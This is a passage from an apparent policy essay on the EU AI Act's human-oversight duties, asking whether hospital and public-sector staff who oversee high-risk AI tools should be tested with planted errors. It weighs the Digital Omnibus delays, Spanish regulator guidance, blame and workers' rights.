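The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by matching faces to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This rule doesn't require a test either, though a test would show how much the second person adds. If each person wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 9% of false matches. If the same lookalikes fool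 both people, the share they both confirm could stay close to 30%.

Article 4, on AI literacy, covers all AI systems, and EU lawmakers weakened it this year. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, they need only take measures to support the development of AI literacy and don't have to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers said a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and was a particular burden on smaller ones.

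This disclaimer covers only the literacy duty. The Omnibus left Article 26's sentence on competence unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. A hospital therefore doesn't have to show that a nurse can pass a test on AI, but if the nurse's tool is high-risk, the hospital must still assign its oversight to someone competent.

### When the duties start, and for which tools

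The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a page by Slovenia's regulator, AKOS. The Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26 from August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The articles will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

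Even then, many tools will be exempt. A system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly. But if it is intended for use by public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by August 2030 even without such a change, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also notes.

The tool that looks for bleeding in head scans is probably high-risk if it needs an outside assessment as a medical device. The summary tool is harder to classify. Its vendor could say that it just saves nurses time, and the Omnibus excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance or efficiency from the Act's definition of a safety component. But that definition also includes components whose failure endangers health, and a wrong dose in a summary could endanger a patient. If the tool isn't high-risk, neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies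 to it, and the hospital has only the weakened literacy duty.

The Omnibus also allows the Commission to relax some duties for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well. It can relax Article 14 but not Article 26. A hospital could therefore have to find competent overseers for a medical device whose provider no longer has to meet all of Article 14's design requirements.

### Guidance and standards

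The most specific official advice on testing overseers comes from Spain's AI regulator. AESIA (2025) recommends that providers build a "forced error" mode into high-risk systems that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. Deployers would use this mode before a system goes live and during staff training, and analyse how people respond. In one example, a system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose, and the doctor has to notice, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one.

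This is effectively a test with planted errors. But the guide isn't binding, and AESIA doesn't specify a pass mark, the number of errors or a method for counting the correct doses that a doctor wrongly rejects. The agency would also allow the mode only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could cause a real one. That precaution is sensible, but it means the mode can't measure how well people do in ordinary work.

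ISO/IEC 42105, an international standard on human oversight of AI, was close to publication in June 2026. ISO's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* listed it in the last steps of production, though ISO's French-language page still listed it at the final vote. The standard offers organisations of every type guidance on controlling and monitoring AI systems throughout their life cycle. Its published summary doesn't mention testing overseers.

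A European draft, prEN 18229-3, could matter more in law. Authorities presume that a system complies with the Act if it follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October 2026 as the end of the public comment period. The draft contains requirements as well as guidance, but according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, it is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market. It may therefore do more to clarify what a good screen looks like than what makes the nurse using it competent. The Commission also has to write guidelines on applying Articles 14 and 26, and these would be an obvious place to explain what counts as evidence of competence.

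### Checklists and experiments

Until somebody explains that, deployers will have to decide for themselves how to show that they comply. A position paper by Langer and colleagues presents no new data but clearly compares two ways of checking compliance.

An auditor with a checklist might confirm that the overseer has been told about automation bias and has attended a course, and that the system has a stop button. This is cheap, and any auditor can do it, but it can lead the auditor to assume that oversight works when nobody has looked at the overseer's decisions. Some organisations have even less evidence. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, teams often point to an organisational chart as proof that they have met Article 26.

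The alternative is to have overseers monitor the system for a set time while a tester records whether they notice faulty outputs, step in when necessary and overrule the outputs they should. The table applies both methods to Article 26. Its entries are suggestions, not legal requirements.

| What Article 26 requires | Evidence for a checklist | Evidence from a test |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | A professional qualification | Hit and false-alarm rates on planted errors |
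| Training | A record of attendance | Whether those rates improve on new errors weeks later |
| Authority | A line in the job description | How long she takes to stop the system in a drill |
| Support | A staffing plan | Whether her hit rate holds up at the end of a full shift |

Langer and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks of testing. It requires people who can run and interpret experiments, and a result from one workplace may not apply to another. Nobody knows how often to repeat the tests. Some tests also have no agreed correct answers. The Act aims to protect fundamental rights, including fair treatment, but there are several definitions of fairness and no system can satisfy all of them at once. An overseer who approves a decision as fair might be right under one definition and wrong under another.

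They suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can give a clear pass even when oversight is failing. The nurse has her certificate and the stop button works, yet she still approves nearly everything. It would be better to decide who gets tested by how much harm a missed error could do, and also to test a random sample of the organisations that passed the checklist.

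### The case for requiring tests

An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the Act was still a proposal, argued for mandatory tests. It opens with the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car in the United States in 2018. The car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes and gave its operator only 0.2 seconds' warning to take over before the collision.

The article made three recommendations. The Act should acknowledge that human oversight sometimes can't work. As part of the assessment that high-risk systems already need, providers should have to run randomised controlled trials to find out whether and how people can oversee each system successfully. If people can't prevent a system's biases, nobody should use it in its current form. The final Article 14 doesn't require a trial.

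The article presents its evidence briefly. It describes, without figures, a new experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It also describes cases in which oversight succeeded, such as child welfare experts who corrected wrong advice. This mixture supports the proposal better than a list of failures would, because if oversight works for some systems and not for others, somebody has to test each one to find out.

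A trial of this kind tests a system with a sample of people, so it can show that a typical radiologist notices most of a tool's mistakes. An employer would still have to test a particular radiologist to find out whether she does.

Making testing voluntary also gives organizations a legal reason to avoid it. Suppose two hospitals use the same high-risk tool, and the nurses at both catch 40% of its errors. The first hospital tests its nurses and files the results. The second only records their attendance at training. If a patient is harmed, the first hospital's test results could be used as evidence that its overseers lacked the necessary competence, while the second can produce training certificates. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise against optional testing. A general duty to test would remove the second hospital's advantage.

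Nor would such a duty be new in principle, since US nuclear reactor operators already have to take an annual operating test.

### Why a legal test could make things worse

The most serious objection applies to oversight rules in general. Ben Green, a public policy scholar, argues that they legitimise systems people can't supervise. An authority that wants to use a doubtful algorithm can answer its critics by promising that a person will check every decision. The debate then shifts from whether to use the algorithm to who will check it.

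A mandatory test could strengthen that answer, because the authority could now promise a certified person. But it could also help the authority defend a discriminatory system. In another of AESIA's examples, a system that recommends welfare payments proposes an amount that doesn't fit a family's income, and the official has to spot the mistake. An official could get a perfect score on a test of such errors and never notice that the system pays one ethnic group less on average, because that difference is visible only across many cases.

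The pass mark could have the same effect. If a regulator asked for a 90% hit rate and hardly anyone reached it, deployers would press for a lower standard instead of giving up their systems. The negotiated standard would then look like a scientific finding about what is safe.

The second objection is about blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the human operator, even if she had little control over it. The car's operator in 2018 had been sitting for almost 20 minutes in a vehicle that needed nothing from her, and then got a fifth of a second's warning. No amount of skill would have let her respond to that alert in time, though a more attentive operator might have seen the danger before it. AESIA's guide shows how easily official advice can put responsibility on the individual. In its discussion of automation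 bias, it places final responsibility for a decision on the people who interact with the system. (Elsewhere it assigns responsibility more broadly, to people at the provider and the deployer.)

A certificate could make this worse. If a nurse without one misses a wrong dose, her lawyer can ask why the hospital gave her the job. If a nurse who passed a test last month misses it, the hospital can reply that she was able to catch the error and must have been careless.

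Once a score has legal consequences, employers will also coach people for the test. A reviewer could raise her hit rate during the test by flagging more outputs. A limit on false alarms would prevent that, but not more specific coaching. If every hospital uses the vendor's forced-error mode, everyone will soon know the planted errors, and reviewers may get better at finding only those. The vendor also has a reason to plant easy errors, since high scores make its product look safe.

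### Costs and workers' rights

A proper test takes much more staff time per reviewer in a small organisation. If a test uses 200 summaries and two pharmacists each need five minutes to check each summary, they will spend 33 hours between them before any nurse sits the test. That is 50 minutes per reviewer at a hospital with 40 reviewers, but nearly 17 hours per reviewer at a clinic with two. Langer and colleagues point out that vague rules are also hard on small businesses, because those without a compliance department can't tell whether they are doing enough and may decide not to use AI at all.

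Providers could pay for most of this by preparing the test once for all their customers, which would spread that cost over everyone who buys the tool. The clinic would still have to add some cases of its own, because its patients and records may differ. An independent body should choose the errors and replace them regularly.

Overseers also need protection from being dismissed over a test they failed by chance. Suppose the pass mark is a 75% hit rate on 100 planted errors, and a hospital has 40 nurses who all catch 80% of errors in the long run. On average, three or four of them would fail by chance alone. A second attempt would clear nearly all of them, but it would also raise the chance of passing for a nurse whose true rate is 70%, from 16% to 30%. In this example, an employer that dismissed nurses after one failed test would be dismissing them mostly because of bad luck.

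The Act already offers workers some protection. Employers must tell affected staff and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, though this duty covers the AI system and doesn't mention tests of the people overseeing it. EU data protection law applies to personal data that organisations process to meet their duties under the Act. That would include a named nurse's hit rate, so she could ask to see it. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also leaves member states free to protect workers better when employers use AI, and to allow collective agreements that do so. A union could try to negotiate advance notice of monitoring, a right to a second test, and a rule that the hospital uses scores for training before it uses them for discipline.

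### Testing the arrangement, and withdrawing systems that fail

Many of these problems arise because the test assesses oversight as one person's ability. Article 26 also requires authority and support. A legal test could therefore assess the whole arrangement, with the usual staff working on their usual screens, handling their normal number of cases and having their normal power to stop the system.

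Suppose the nurses catch 55% of planted errors when they check 300 summaries per shift and 80% when they check 150. The hospital has then failed at the higher workload, and it can fix this by hiring more people or checking fewer summaries. The regulator would need only the overall rates, so the hospital wouldn't have to name any nurses.

Such results could also protect overseers from unfair blame. If 2% of summaries are wrong, a nurse who checks 300 per shift will be given six wrong ones on average. Even if she catches 90% of them, she will miss about 130 over 220 shifts. A hospital that has measured how often she catches errors knows this in advance and has chosen to accept it, which makes it harder to treat one of those 130 as her failure. This would work only if the law required the hospital to keep the results and produce them after an accident.

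Green's objection is harder to answer, because testing the whole arrangement can still miss errors that nobody thought to plant. A partial answer is to give failed tests consequences for the system, as The Parliament Magazine's third recommendation does for biases that people can't prevent. Article 26 already has a similar rule. A deployer must suspend use of a system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present certain risks. The article doesn't mention failed oversight tests, but a hospital that found its nurses were missing most of a tool's dangerous errors would arguably have such a reason.

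But automatic withdrawal would sometimes do harm. The hospital's new model made ten errors per 1,000 summaries, and the nurse caught one of them. If staff writing summaries by hand would make 25, withdrawing the model because she failed the test would raise the number of errors reaching the wards from nine to 25. A better rule would forbid the hospital from counting her as a safeguard. The hospital would then have to show that the model is acceptable at ten errors per 1,000 with nobody checking it, improve the arrangement until it passes, or stop using the model. The same rule would be much harsher on a system that is acceptable only because a person is supposed to catch its mistakes. Green's argument applies most directly to such systems, and a failed test should lead to their withdrawal.
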